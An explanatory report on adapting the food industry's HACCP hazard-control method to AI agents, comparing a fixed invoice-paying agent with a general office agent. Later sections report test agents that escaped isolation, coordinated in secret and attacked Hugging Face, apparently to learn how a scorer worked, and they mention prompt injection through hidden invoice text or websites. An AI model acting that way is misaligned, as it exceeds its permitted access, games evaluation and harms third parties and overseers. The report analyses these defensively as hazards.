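# Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points for Open-Ended AI Agents

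## The food-safety method and the agents it would be applied to

Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) is the food industry's standard method for preventing foodborne illness. A company lists what could make its product dangerous at each step of production, identifies the steps where control is essential, sets a measurable limit for each of those steps, and checks during production that the limits are met. The aim is to prevent unsafe food rather than detect it by testing the finished product. AI agents, in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools, pose a similar problem because they can do harm at many points during a task, and inspecting the finished work may come too late. Whether HACCP would suit agents depends on whether its assumptions about factories also hold for them.

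### From astronaut food to a general standard

In the early 1960s NASA needed food that would not make astronauts ill on the way to the Moon. According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the job went to Paul Lachance at NASA and Howard Bauman, a microbiologist at the food company Pillsbury. They began in the usual way, testing finished food and destroying any batch that showed irregularities. Sources give two explanations for the food shortage that resulted, and both could easily be true. Food Safety Magazine attributes it to the testing, which used up so much product that little remained to eat. Weinroth, Belk and Belk (2018), in *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide*, attribute it to NASA's strict limits on pathogens (disease-causing microbes), which little of the food could meet.

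Detecting rare contamination by testing takes many samples. If one portion in a hundred carries *Salmonella* and the test never misses it, someone who tests 60 portions at random still has a 55% chance of finding nothing (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). A 95% chance of detecting it takes 299 portions, or 2,995 if only one portion in a thousand is contaminated, and tested portions can't be eaten. Real contamination is also patchy. *The outbreak that changed meat and poultry inspection systems worldwide* (Murano, Cross and Riggs, 2018) points out that a clean 25-gram sample guarantees nothing about the rest of the lot.

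HACCP grew out of spacecraft engineering. From 1963 the Apollo Program Office issued reliability guidelines to its contractors, based partly on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a military method for finding the places where a system could fail. NASA counted food as critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman applied spacecraft rules to it. They arrived at three principles: analyse the hazards, find the points in the process where control is possible, and monitor those points with frequent measurements. Bauman later wrote that the better system "would require a hazard analysis on each product and each line". Companies still work that way. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three North American plants and, NASA reports, keeps a separate HACCP plan for each. A method that requires such specific plans is awkward to apply to an agent that accepts any task.

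Pillsbury presented the method publicly in 1971, and regulators took it up mostly after people had died. Two deaths from botulism in canned soup that summer led the canners themselves to ask for regulation, and HACCP rules for low-acid canned food followed in 1973. Meat took another twenty years. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain made more than 600 people ill and killed four children. At that time, Murano and colleagues report, no more than 300 of over 7,000 federally inspected meat and poultry plants were voluntarily using HACCP on raw products. The US Department of Agriculture then made it compulsory, in a rule that took final form in 1996. (How far HACCP itself has reduced illness is harder to establish.)

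By 1997 the three principles had grown to seven, according to *HACCP-Based Programs for Preventing Disease and Injury from Premise Plumbing*. That paper is about using the method on water systems in buildings, so HACCP has already been extended beyond the food industry, though only to plumbing, which has a fixed layout.

### Five tasks and seven principles

Two texts set out the method, and they agree on nearly everything. *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997) comes from the National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods (NACMCF), which advises the US government. *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022) is part of the Codex Alimentarius, the international food code.

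Before anyone applies the principles, there are five preliminary tasks:

1. Assemble a team.
2. Describe the food and how it reaches its buyers.
3. Describe its intended use and who will eat it, since infants and hospital patients are more vulnerable than most.
4. Draw a flow diagram of the process.
5. Check the diagram against the plant itself.

The HACCP team should include people from different disciplines and people who work in the operation. NACMCF warns that a plan developed entirely by outsiders may be wrong or incomplete. Under Codex, someone should compare the flow diagram with the real process during all stages and hours of operation, presumably because the night shift may work differently.

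The seven principles follow. The 1997 wording is the plainer of the two, and the Codex text mostly tightens it.

| Principle | NACMCF, 1997 | What Codex Alimentarius, 2022, changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conduct a hazard analysis | Adds the identification of control measures |
| 2 | Determine the critical control points | Nothing |
| 3 | Establish critical limits | Requires "validated" limits, with evidence that they control the hazard |
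| 4 | Establish monitoring procedures | Speaks of a "system" for monitoring control |
| 5 | Establish corrective actions | Ties them to a breach of a critical limit |
| 6 | Establish verification procedures | Puts validation of the plan first |
| 7 | Establish record-keeping and documentation procedures | Little beyond the wording |

NACMCF defines a hazard as a biological, chemical or physical agent "reasonably likely to cause illness or injury in the absence of its control". Codex defines it more broadly, as anything in food that could harm health, and calls the narrower class "significant hazards". Under both definitions, the plan includes only hazards that are likely and serious enough.

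A critical control point is a step where the plant can act against a hazard and where doing so is "essential" for keeping the hazard out of the food, removing it, or making it acceptably small. The word "essential" keeps the list short, because a plant can control something at almost every step, but most steps are only ordinary control points.

A critical limit separates safe from unsafe operation at a critical control point. NACMCF defines it as a maximum or minimum value, while Codex Alimentarius accepts any criterion that is "observable or measurable", such as a pump setting or the presence of the correct allergen label. An agent's actions seldom have a physical quantity to measure, such as temperature, so the broader Codex definition is easier to apply to them.

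A deviation is a failure to meet a critical limit, and a corrective action is what the plant does about it. Validation means showing that the plan will control the hazards if people follow it. Verification means checking, in ways other than routine monitoring, that the plan is sound and that people follow it.

A HACCP plan builds on prerequisite programmes, which cover cleaning, pest control, staff hygiene, supplier checks and other general conditions throughout the plant. FAO's *Introduction to Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2023) warns that where these programmes are weak, the HACCP plan has to deal with hygiene problems as well, so it needs more critical control points and becomes harder to manage.

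### The example of the beef patties

NACMCF's worked example is a plant that makes frozen cooked beef patties. The flow diagram has ten steps: receiving the beef, grinding, mixing, forming, cooking, freezing, boxing, distributing, reheating and serving. The steps run in sequence without branching.

The hazards are *Salmonella* and *E. coli* O157:H7, the strain that caused the 1993 outbreak. The team weighs each by severity and likelihood. *Salmonella* is moderately likely in raw meat and this *E. coli* is very unlikely, but the team includes both in the plan because such infections can kill children and old people, and undercooked patties have caused them before.

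In the committee's contrasting example, frozen, pre-cooked, boned chicken may pick up *Staphylococcus aureus* from workers' hands, but the bacterium makes enough toxin to cause illness only after multiplying to about a million per gram. The plant's handling and rapid freezing prevent that, so the plan leaves the hazard out. A team can justify leaving out a hazard only when it knows this much about it.

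For the patties, cooking is the critical control point. Reheating would kill bacteria too, but it happens in somebody else's kitchen.

To set the limit, the team needs to know how many bacteria the raw patties probably carry, how well those bacteria withstand heat, what affects how a patty heats, and which part of it heats slowest. The team in the example settles on a treatment equivalent to 155°F (about 68°C) for 16 seconds.

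Behind a number like this stands a target for how many bacteria must die. NACMCF gives as an example "a 5D reduction in *Salmonella*". One D, or decimal reduction, cuts the bacteria to a tenth of their number. Five of them in a row cut it by 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, which is 100,000-fold. At a constant temperature the usual model is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

where N₀ is the starting number of bacteria, N the number left after time t, and D the time that kills 90% of them. After a 5D treatment, a patty that began with 1,000 *Salmonella* cells has on average 0.01 left, or one surviving cell in every hundred such patties. A patty that began with ten million still has a hundred. The limit is therefore only as good as the estimate of what comes in with the raw meat.

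The formula also shows why a small shortfall in cooking time matters. If, for illustration, 16 seconds delivered exactly 5D, D would be 3.2 seconds. A patty that got only 8 seconds would then receive 2.5D, which cuts the bacteria about 316-fold instead of 100,000-fold.

While the line is running, workers at the plant measure heat rather than count bacteria, because laboratory results take too long and samples miss too much. One plant in the example sets limits on oven temperature and humidity, belt speed, and the thickness and composition of the patties, which together ensure that every patty gets the required 16 seconds of heat. Another measures the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven. Dairies likewise rely on the time and temperature of pasteurisation instead of testing each batch of milk for surviving bacteria.

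If a measurement misses the limit, the plant has to find and correct the cause, decide what to do with the affected food, and record both. If the belt has been running too fast, continuous monitoring shows which patties went through too quickly, while hourly checks leave every patty since the last good reading suspect. Workers set those patties aside, and the plant may cook them again, divert them to another use or destroy them. Codex Alimentarius calls for specific corrective actions to be written in advance for every critical control point.

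### What the example relies on

The patty plan looks like common sense, and it works because of four conditions that a food technologist would hardly think to mention.

Every patty goes through the ten steps in the flow diagram in the same order, so one analysis of those steps covers every patty the plant makes until someone changes the line.

Food-safety teams know the hazards from past illness. They know, for example, that *E. coli* O157:H7 in hamburgers can kill children. But companies can still fail to control a known hazard. In 2002, nine years after the Jack in the Box outbreak, contaminated ground beef from a Conagra plant in Colorado led to a recall of 19 million pounds. Murano and colleagues, two of whom had held senior government posts in meat safety, write that one cause was that many companies had judged the bacterium not "reasonably likely to occur".

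Food producers can quickly measure temperature and time instead of testing for bacteria. This works because the relation between heat and bacterial death is stable enough that a laboratory can establish it once and producers can then rely on those measurements.

Because frozen patties keep, the plant can hold them in the warehouse if the oven chart looks wrong and decide what to do before anyone eats them. The Codex Alimentarius monitoring rules are built around this ability to hold food back, and they require plants to detect problems early enough to isolate the affected food.

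### Two agents

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through multi-step tasks, and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the loop that an agent runs. Given a task, the language model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, observes the result and updates its working state. It repeats these steps until the task is complete or the agent reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns or a spending cap. A tool call is a single action through software, such as sending an email or running a command.

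Two invented agents can serve as test cases. The invoice agent pays a company's suppliers. It has five tools: a mailbox reader, a document reader, a purchasing database, a payment system and a ledger. It always takes the same six steps:

1. Fetch an invoice from the mailbox.
2. Extract the supplier, the amount and the bank account.
3. Match the invoice to a purchase order in the database.
4. Compare the bank account with the one on file.
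5. Submit the payment.
6. Enter it in the ledger.

In some agents, ordinary program code fixes the order of the steps, and the language model works only within them, for instance to read an untidy invoice. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) presents a framework in which developers write the branching into code instead of prompting the model to decide what comes next.

The general office agent has twelve tools: a browser, a shell (a command line that can run other programs), email, files, payments, a calendar, contacts, spreadsheets, a document editor, team chat, a customer database and electronic signatures. It takes any instruction an employee types, and the model chooses every step. It may book a flight and, an hour later, tidy a shared folder or answer a customer's complaint.

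The invoice agent closely resembles the patty line. It has a fixed flow diagram. Many of its hazards, such as duplicate payments, wrong amounts and fraudulent changes of bank details, are familiar to accounts departments, although a language model may add new ones. Fast measurements are also available, since a program can compare the amount on the invoice with the amount on the order in milliseconds. This comparison will not detect a fraudulent order, just as an oven thermometer will not detect glass in the meat. A payment can also wait in a queue if the agent's builder designs the payment step to put it there. The invoice agent therefore meets all four conditions, though its list of hazards may be incomplete.

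The general office agent does not meet the condition of having a fixed flow diagram. Six tool calls drawn from twelve tools can form 12^6, or nearly three million, sequences, even ignoring what each call contains. Food companies with many products group them by preparation method, and a similar grouping may help here, but the agent would still need more than one diagram.

It does better on the other three conditions, but meets them only in part. Some hazards are known from past incidents, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends using repositories of AI risks and incidents as libraries of recognised hazards. But the same paper calls a full enumeration of the harms from AI systems "intractable" because there are so many possible pathways. A team that knew every past incident could still miss a new hazard, as a meat plant would have missed *E. coli* O157:H7 before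 anyone had identified it.

Some agent actions are easier to measure than others. A payment has an amount and a recipient that are easy to check, but no comparable number distinguishes a harmless email from one that discloses a client's secrets. A second language model can judge the email instead. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a design in which a verifier criticises each proposed action until it accepts one or runs out of attempts. The verifier and the agent use the same underlying model, so they may well miss the same problems, whereas an oven thermometer works independently of the meat it measures.

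Only some of this agent's work can be held back. A draft email can wait for approval, but a sent one can't be taken back, and neither can a confidential file once the browser has uploaded it to a public site. Software can return an agent to an earlier saved state, but that does not reverse what its tools have already done outside. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* treats this mismatch as a distinct engineering problem. The remedies it covers include checking outputs before they take effect, which is closer to keeping the boxes in the warehouse, and pairing actions with others that compensate for them if the work fails partway, which is more like a recall.

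Food-safety specialists have begun to think about AI in HACCP terms, but mainly about AI in their own plants. In the Institute of Food Technologists' *Expert Q&A*, an expert advises treating a possible misreading by AI as a failure mode that calls for an intervention, typically a human verification step, but reports no test of this advice. Nobody appears to have published a trial of HACCP on general-purpose agents, so the case for using it rests on evidence about its separate steps.

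## Describing the agent's work without listing every task

A HACCP team has to draw the flow diagram and check it on site before it can look for hazards at each step. Both jobs are easy for the invoice agent, because its six steps become six boxes in a row, with an exit for invoices that match no order. Five tools could fill six steps in 5^6, or 15,625, ways, but the agent's procedure is only one of them.

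The team would check the diagram against the agent's tool-call logs instead of walking through a plant. Those logs should include the last day of the month, when invoices pile up, and a night when the payment system stopped responding and the agent had to retry. People easily forget to include retries in the diagram, and a retry can cause the agent to pay a supplier twice.

The general office agent has no fixed sequence to draw. If a task takes ten steps and the agent may use any of its twelve tools at each one, the number of possible sequences is

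12^10 = 61,917,364,224

or about 62 billion. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need almost 2,000 years. Most of these sequences are pointless (ten calendar look-ups in a row, for instance), so the figure exaggerates the work. But it also ignores what each call contains, and in that respect it is far too low. Logs are less help with this agent as well, because they show only what employees have asked for so far.

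### How restaurants cope with long menus

Restaurants have a milder version of this problem. *Managing Food Safety* (2006), a US Food and Drug Administration manual for restaurants and food shops, describes a trade with "an almost endless number of production techniques, products, menu items, and ingredients", many of which change often. A manufacturer can follow one product through the plant, but a kitchen works on many dishes at once. The manual concludes that "textbook" HACCP is impractical in most of these businesses.

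FDA's alternative is the process approach. The kitchen sorts its dishes by how it prepares them, then analyses hazards and applies controls for each group instead of each dish. It sorts them by counting the complete trips the food makes through the temperature danger zone, between 41°F and 135°F (5°C and 57°C), where bacteria multiply.

| Process | Typical flow | Complete trips through the danger zone | Examples |
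|---|---|---|---|
| No cook step | Receive, store, prepare, hold, serve | None | Salad greens, sliced cheese, raw oysters |
| Same-day service | Receive, store, prepare, cook, hold, serve | One | Hamburgers, fried chicken |
| Complex preparation | Receive, store, prepare, cook, cool, reheat, hold hot, serve | Two or more | Chilli, gravy, large roasts |

The manual's example is a kitchen with dozens of same-day dishes, including baked chicken and meatloaf. Chicken may carry *Campylobacter* and ground beef may carry *E. coli* O157:H7, but proper cooking kills both. Keeping the food hot afterwards stops bacteria that survive cooking as spores from multiplying. One analysis therefore covers both dishes, and the kitchen needs at most three tables instead of one per dish.

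Some details still depend on the dish. Chicken has to reach 165°F for 15 seconds and meatloaf 155°F for 15 seconds. The refrigeration and hot-holding limits are the same for both, and rules on handwashing, sick employees and keeping raw meat away from ready-to-eat food apply to the whole kitchen.

Dishes with the same name can belong to different groups. Chicken salad made from canned chicken needs no cooking, so it goes in the first group, while chicken salad made from raw chicken goes in the third. A sandwich may combine ingredients from several groups.

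According to the FDA, managing hazards by process controls them as well as writing a plan for every product. The biological argument for this is sound, because heat kills the bacteria in any dish and warmth lets the survivors grow.

The approach has exceptions. Nerney (2026), in *FDA Food Code Requirements for ROP*, lists specialised processes for which the Food Code, FDA's model set of rules for restaurants and shops, requires a separate HACCP plan and a variance (official permission to depart from the ordinary rules). They include:

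- smoking food to preserve it, rather than for flavour
- curing
- preserving food with additives or vinegar
- sprouting seeds or beans
- keeping live shellfish in a display tank
- some kinds of reduced-oxygen packaging.

The local regulator can add other processes. The Rhode Island Department of Health gives vinegar in sushi rice and fermentation in kimchi as examples, so an ordinary restaurant may need one of these plans. In many of these processes, safety depends on acidity, salt or a lack of oxygen, and meeting the group's temperature limits doesn't show that these are right. The regulator must approve the plan and can ask for the records.

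### Three classes of action

An agent's equivalent of the menu is the list of things it can do. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) offers two useful ways to divide that list. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes agents that can only read from a system from those that can also write to it, and names the reversibility of actions as one of the factors that determine risk. Put together, these give three classes:

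- **Read-only actions** retrieve information and change nothing, such as opening a document.
- **Reversible actions** change something that the agent or its operator can put back before it affects anyone else, such as renaming a private folder.
- **Consequential actions** affect other people, or nobody can undo them. Sending an email and releasing a payment both belong here.

With three classes instead of twelve tools, ten steps give 3^10, or 59,049, ordered sequences. That is about a million times fewer than before, but still far too many to analyse. A team can instead ignore order and repetition and record only which classes a task contains. Each class is either present or absent, and a task must contain at least one, so there are 2^3 − 1 = 7 combinations. A team could write seven analyses in a few days.

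Each class would have its own general controls. For read-only actions, these are mostly permissions and restrictions on sources. Reversible actions need a saved copy that the agent can restore, and consequential actions need a pause before they take effect. As with chicken and meatloaf, actions that share a control can still need different limits. A payment needs a maximum amount, and an email needs a list of acceptable recipients.

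Some tasks would still need their own plan, as curing meat does in a restaurant. Good candidates are changing the agent's own permissions, signing contracts and deleting records in bulk. Restaurants have an official list of such exceptions, but a company using an agent would have to write its own and would probably leave something out.

The classes are most useful if consequential actions are rare, because people can then look at each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that they are. In a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by Anthropic customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If each step of a ten-step task independently had that chance of being irreversible, about 8% of tasks would contain at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992^10 ≈ 0.077).

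An office agent's rate of consequential actions would almost certainly be higher than 0.8%. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files many times, and sampling by call gives extra weight to agents that make many calls. The 0.8% also covers only irreversible actions, while the consequential class includes anything that affects other people. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand for privacy reasons. The figure is good evidence that irreversible actions were a small minority of what agents did in late 2025 and early 2026, but it is weak evidence of the rate in any particular office.

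### Where the grouping breaks down

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to send a client some background before a meeting. The agent opens a shared folder that the employee is allowed to read and finds a price list negotiated with the client's competitor. It then emails the client a summary that includes those prices. The agent had permission to read the folder and to email the client, but together these actions leaked the competitor's confidential prices.

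The seven combinations help only a little here. They show that a leak is possible when a task contains both read-only and consequential actions, but most of the tasks that make an office agent useful, such as checking a calendar and sending a reminder, contain both.

Taking order into account does not help much either. A leak requires reading before sending, so a team might flag only the sequences in which a read-only action comes somewhere before a consequential one. That rule would still flag 52,905 of the 59,049 possible sequences of classes, or about 90%. Real tasks are not spread evenly over these sequences, but most work involves reading before acting. To catch the leak, a rule has to follow the information through the whole sequence, because neither the reading nor the sending creates the hazard by itself.

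Kitchens have a similar problem when raw chicken and salad share a cutting board. The FDA handles it with rules for the whole kitchen, and its three groups were not designed to cover it. The rule for raw chicken is simple because it must always be kept away from salad. An equally simple rule wouldn't work for an office agent, which has to move information from files into emails all day, when only some of that information is secret.

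The classes also do not line up with the tools, as a few examples show.

| Tool | Read-only | Reversible | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Search the mailbox | Save a draft | Send a message |
| Files | Open a document | Rename a private folder | Share a folder with a client |
| Payments | Look up a balance | Queue a payment | Release the payment |
| Browser | Read a page | Put a ticket in a basket | Buy the ticket |
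| Shell | List a directory | Edit a file that has a saved copy | Send a file to an outside server |

For email, files and payments, the builder can fix this by giving different classes of action separate commands, such as "save a draft" and "send a message". A program can then tell the class from the command's name. This is harder for the shell and the browser, because a shell command can start a script that does all three kinds of thing, and a click may open a menu or place an order, depending on the page. IMDA notes that an agent with access to a computer and browser can take any action a person could take with them.

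Classing each tool by the worst thing it can do saves very little work unless the team first limits what the tools can do. Otherwise, every task that uses the shell or the browser counts as consequential, even looking up a train time. If the shell runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network connection and works only on copies of files, the worst it can do is reversible. That won't work for the browser, because its purpose is to reach outside. The builder could limit it to reading approved sites and give purchases a separate tool, but the agent would then be unable to carry out some instructions.

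Restaurants sort dishes by how long they spend in the temperature danger zone, where bacteria multiply, so the categories also reflect what is likely to go wrong. Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be reversed mostly reflects how much of the damage a company can repair. The three classes are a reasonable guide to where to put a pause or keep a backup, but a team still has to work out the hazards some other way.

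### Catalogues of capabilities and tools

Two frameworks published in December 2025 try to fill that gap by tying hazards to what an agent can do, though they catalogue different things. The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework comes mainly from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, and AGENTSAFE comes from three IBM employees.

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, argue for listing an agent's capabilities rather than its tools. Several search tools do much the same thing, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub can both read proposed changes and commit new code. They argue that rules for every tool would be too detailed and soon out of date. Their framework, ARC, lists thirteen capabilities, including code execution, business transactions, internet access and official communication, each with its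 risks and suggested controls. Further risks come from an agent's components, such as its memory, and from its design, such as its access controls. The controls for these risks set a minimum standard for every agent, much as prerequisite programmes do for a factory.

ARC distinguishes agents well. The invoice agent has business transactions, file and data management, and perhaps one or two other capabilities, while the office agent has at least ten of the thirteen. But the office agent has the same capabilities whether it is booking a flight or tidying a folder, so ARC does not distinguish between its tasks. The three action classes distinguish tasks better, and a team could reasonably use them alongside ARC.

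*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) starts from the agent's loop of planning, acting, observing and reflecting. For each phase, a team lists every tool, interface and resource the agent can reach, links these to entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of more than 1,600 risks, and records the results in a risk register. The paper's sample register, for an agent that helps doctors with diagnosis, has six entries. One connects access to patient records with the risk that the agent reveals a patient's identity while summarising a case.

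ARC's objection to cataloguing tools seems weak for an agent with twelve fixed tools, since a team can describe them in a week. The objection gets stronger if employees can connect new tools whenever they like.

Both papers give examples of how read-only actions can cause harm. ARC's register includes prompt injection through malicious websites, in which text on a page tricks the agent into following planted instructions. In an AGENTSAFE example, an agent asked to summarise one patient's record starts querying the entire database. Each query only reads data, but together they are a serious breach of privacy.

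Neither scheme solves the problem of combinations. Khoo and colleagues describe risks from the interaction of two or more capabilities as a common kind of residual risk, which is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied the controls. They leave the organisation to decide whether that risk is acceptable. AGENTSAFE's sample register includes a leak that involves both reading and writing, but only because someone thought to add it.

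ARC's paper applies the framework to two hypothetical agents. For one that researches questions on the web, the register yields 38 applicable risks. The imaginary company scores each from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then keeps those scoring at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. This leaves 10 risks and 17 associated controls. For an agent that writes and deploys simple web apps, the company narrows 48 risks to 25. More remain partly because the likelihood threshold in this example is 3.

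Cutting a list of 38 risks to 10 makes it much more manageable, but the method is questionable because, in both examples, it would drop a risk with the highest possible impact and a likelihood of 2. Under that rule, NACMCF's patty team would have dropped *E. coli* O157:H7, which it kept in the plan because of its severity. A company that adopts ARC should probably keep any risk with a high enough impact, whatever its likelihood.

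The ARC paper says the framework has "no empirical evaluation yet". The closest thing to an evaluation is a pilot of ARCvisor, a web tool that applies ARC. The user describes an agent or supplies its code, language models suggest which capabilities it has and score the risks, and the user corrects the results. In *ARCvisor*, Foo, Khoo and Lee (2025) had governance and engineering team members try the tool on real agents that their organisation was assessing for deployment. They rated it 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy, and all agreed that it cut assessment time by more than half.

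This shows that people can apply the catalogue to real systems and like doing it with the tool, but not that their assessments were right. The pilot was small and internal, the scores are the participants' opinions, and nobody tracked the agents in use to see whether the listed risks were the ones that mattered. GovTech Singapore's *What is Responsible AI?* (2025) mentions agents under test for policy questions and security work, but gives no results from using ARC on them.

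AGENTSAFE has less evidence to support it. The paper illustrates the framework with a healthcare agent and a trading agent. It also proposes running 50 to 100 test scenarios and measuring, for example, the share of prompt injections that the safeguards block, but it reports no results from them. Khan and colleagues leave long-term studies of deployed agents to future work.

Companies already use the simpler idea of limiting what an agent can reach. According to the law firm network Rajah & Tann Asia, an update to IMDA's framework uses Dayos, an automation company, as a case study in restricting an agent's tools and access. But a company can set such limits without either catalogue.

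In the ARCvisor pilot, a participant reported that the tool had missed one of the agent's capabilities. This result deserves more attention than the ratings because ARC derives risks from capabilities. If the user doesn't notice a missing capability, the assessment also omits every risk specific to it. A HACCP team that left the cooking step off its flow diagram would have the same problem, but it would notice the omission when it checked the diagram by walking through the plant.

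## Listing the hazards, and where the lists run out

Once a HACCP team has a flow diagram that matches the real process, it can look for hazards. NACMCF divides this work into two stages. In hazard identification, the team goes through the ingredients, equipment and activities at each step and lists anything that could make the food unsafe. The committee compares this stage to brainstorming, so the team includes unlikely suggestions too. In hazard evaluation, the team judges how severe each hazard is and how likely it is without any control, then decides which ones the plan must address.

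The invoice agent suits this method well. A team from accounts and IT might produce something like this in an afternoon (the ratings are only illustrative):

| Step | Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch | The agent treats a supplier's reminder as a new invoice | Medium | High | Yes |
| 2. Extract | The agent reads 1,250.00 as 125,000 | High | Medium | Yes |
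| 2. Extract | A fraudster hides text in the invoice that redirects the payment | High | Unknown | Yes |
| 3. Match | The agent picks the wrong order from the right supplier | Medium | Medium | Yes |
| 4. Compare | A fraudster has already changed the account on file | High | Low | Yes |
| 5. Pay | The payment system times out and the agent pays again | High | Medium | Yes |
| 6. Record | The agent enters the payment under the wrong cost code | Low | Medium | No |

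The plan omits the wrong cost code because nobody loses money and the accountants correct such errors at the end of the month. It covers the altered bank account, although that is unlikely, because the company might never get the money back.

The team can measure some of these likelihoods, for example by running the agent on 1,000 old invoices whose correct amounts the team knows. If the agent misreads none of them, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, because 0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05. A company that receives 2,000 invoices a month should therefore allow for an average of up to six misread invoices a month.

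The team can't use old invoices to estimate how often the hidden text will appear, because that depends on whether somebody decides to plant it, and one successful theft would probably encourage others. The team keeps that row because of its severity and leaves the likelihood as "unknown".

### The office agent's list

A team could start the same way for the general office agent, with a few rows for each tool. The list would be useful, but it would have gaps that the team could not fill by spending more time on it.

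Hazard lists run out partly because harm often depends on circumstances that can't be seen from the action itself. Suppose an employee asks the agent to delete old drafts from a shared folder. This is usually routine tidying, but if a customer is suing the company and the drafts concern that customer, it destroys evidence. The team could add a row for lawsuits, but then it would also need rows for tax audits, unfinished handovers, and contracts whose only copy is in a folder named "old".

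Whether an agent can safely show a detail can depend on who receives it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM. Some masked sensitive details in their agents' output, but one, whose agent served bank customers, pointed out that a customer may legitimately need to see a transaction ID. Sending the same ID to someone else would be a leak.

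Food can also be safe for one person and dangerous for another. Producers label foods that contain peanuts because people who know they are allergic can then decide whether to eat them. A label does not work for a confidential email, because the recipient has already read the secret by the time anyone could decide.

Steps that are safe separately can also do harm together, as when the agent reads a competitor's price list and then writes to a client. One of the IBM developers described a simple safeguard. The agent would never use a sales database together with Google Search if the database held confidential data that Google Search wasn't approved to receive. Twelve tools make only 66 pairs, so a team could check them all in a day or two. Checking what several agents might do together is much harder.

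In July 2026, agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Together they reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, often because some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to learn something useful to the others.

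A team that lists hazards for one agent at a time would miss this. Checking pairs would not help much either, because 1,200 agents make 719,400 pairs and the attack involved hundreds of agents at once. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks, but the message board at its centre began with an innocent request from one agent for help with a task that was, by mistake, impossible, and few teams would list such a request as a hazard.

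METR's figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable, and because their data lacked some of the messages. The main finding does not depend on the exact numbers. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

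Food-safety teams identify most of their hazards from records of past incidents, but new abilities have no such record. Suppose the office agent never got round a blocked website in a year of work because its model was not good enough at programming. If the company then switches to a stronger model, the clean log and any error rates the team measured will be out of date.

The public record of AI incidents is growing, but it depends on someone collecting them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers.

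The Hugging Face attack shows why logging an incident without investigating it may mislead. The Decoder, drawing on OpenAI's account, reported early on that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. A team that copied the early account into its hazard list would have secured the answers but perhaps left the scoring details where agents could find them.

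### Hazards that plan

A person who wants to contaminate food looks for the step that nobody is watching, whereas bacteria grow wherever conditions allow. In 2013 a contract worker at Aqlifoods, a Japanese company, injected the pesticide malathion into frozen food during manufacture. At least 2,843 people fell mildly ill, and the recall covered 6.4 million packages. A HACCP team would have had little reason to list malathion as a hazard, because nothing in the normal process could have put it in the food.

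The FDA deals with deliberate contamination under a separate rule, 21 CFR Part 121, which Congress called for in a 2011 food-safety law. FDA's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016) explains the reasoning. Some commenters argued that HACCP was the wrong model because food safety deals with known risks, while deliberate attacks are unpredictable and keep changing. The agency partly agreed, so it kept the general outline of HACCP but loosened the requirements.

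One reason is that protective measures against an attacker are hard to validate. A laboratory can show that 16 seconds at 155°F kills enough *Salmonella*, but no experiment can show that a lock on a tank stops 99.999% of poisoners, so the rule does not require validation or product testing. The other reason is that a lapse matters less. Undercooked patties may well be unsafe, while a tank left unlocked for an hour almost certainly contains only what it should. Under the rule, the company has to correct the lapse but does not have to assess all the food that went through in that hour.

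Instead of a hazard analysis, the company carries out a vulnerability assessment. The text of the rule, in eCFR's *Mitigation Strategies to Protect Food Against Intentional Adulteration* (2016), requires it to evaluate three things at every step:

- how much harm to public health would follow if someone added a contaminant
- how easily a person could physically reach the product
- how able an attacker would be to contaminate it successfully.

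The assessment must consider an inside attacker because the agency had identified insiders as the highest threat through its contacts with the intelligence community and its work with industry. The company must also explain in writing why each step is or is not vulnerable, so a reviewer can see which steps it ruled out as well as which it kept.

None of the three questions covers the likelihood of an attack. The FDA could not estimate that likelihood, so it calculated how many attacks the rule would have to prevent to cover its costs. The rule would break even if it prevented one catastrophic terrorist attack, with thousands of deaths, every 270 to 460 years. For attacks like those the United States has already had, it would have to prevent 28 to 48 a year.

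The same calculation works for an agent. A control that costs $20,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents one $2 million leak every hundred years. Somebody still has to judge whether leaks are at least that frequent, but this is easier than estimating the probability.

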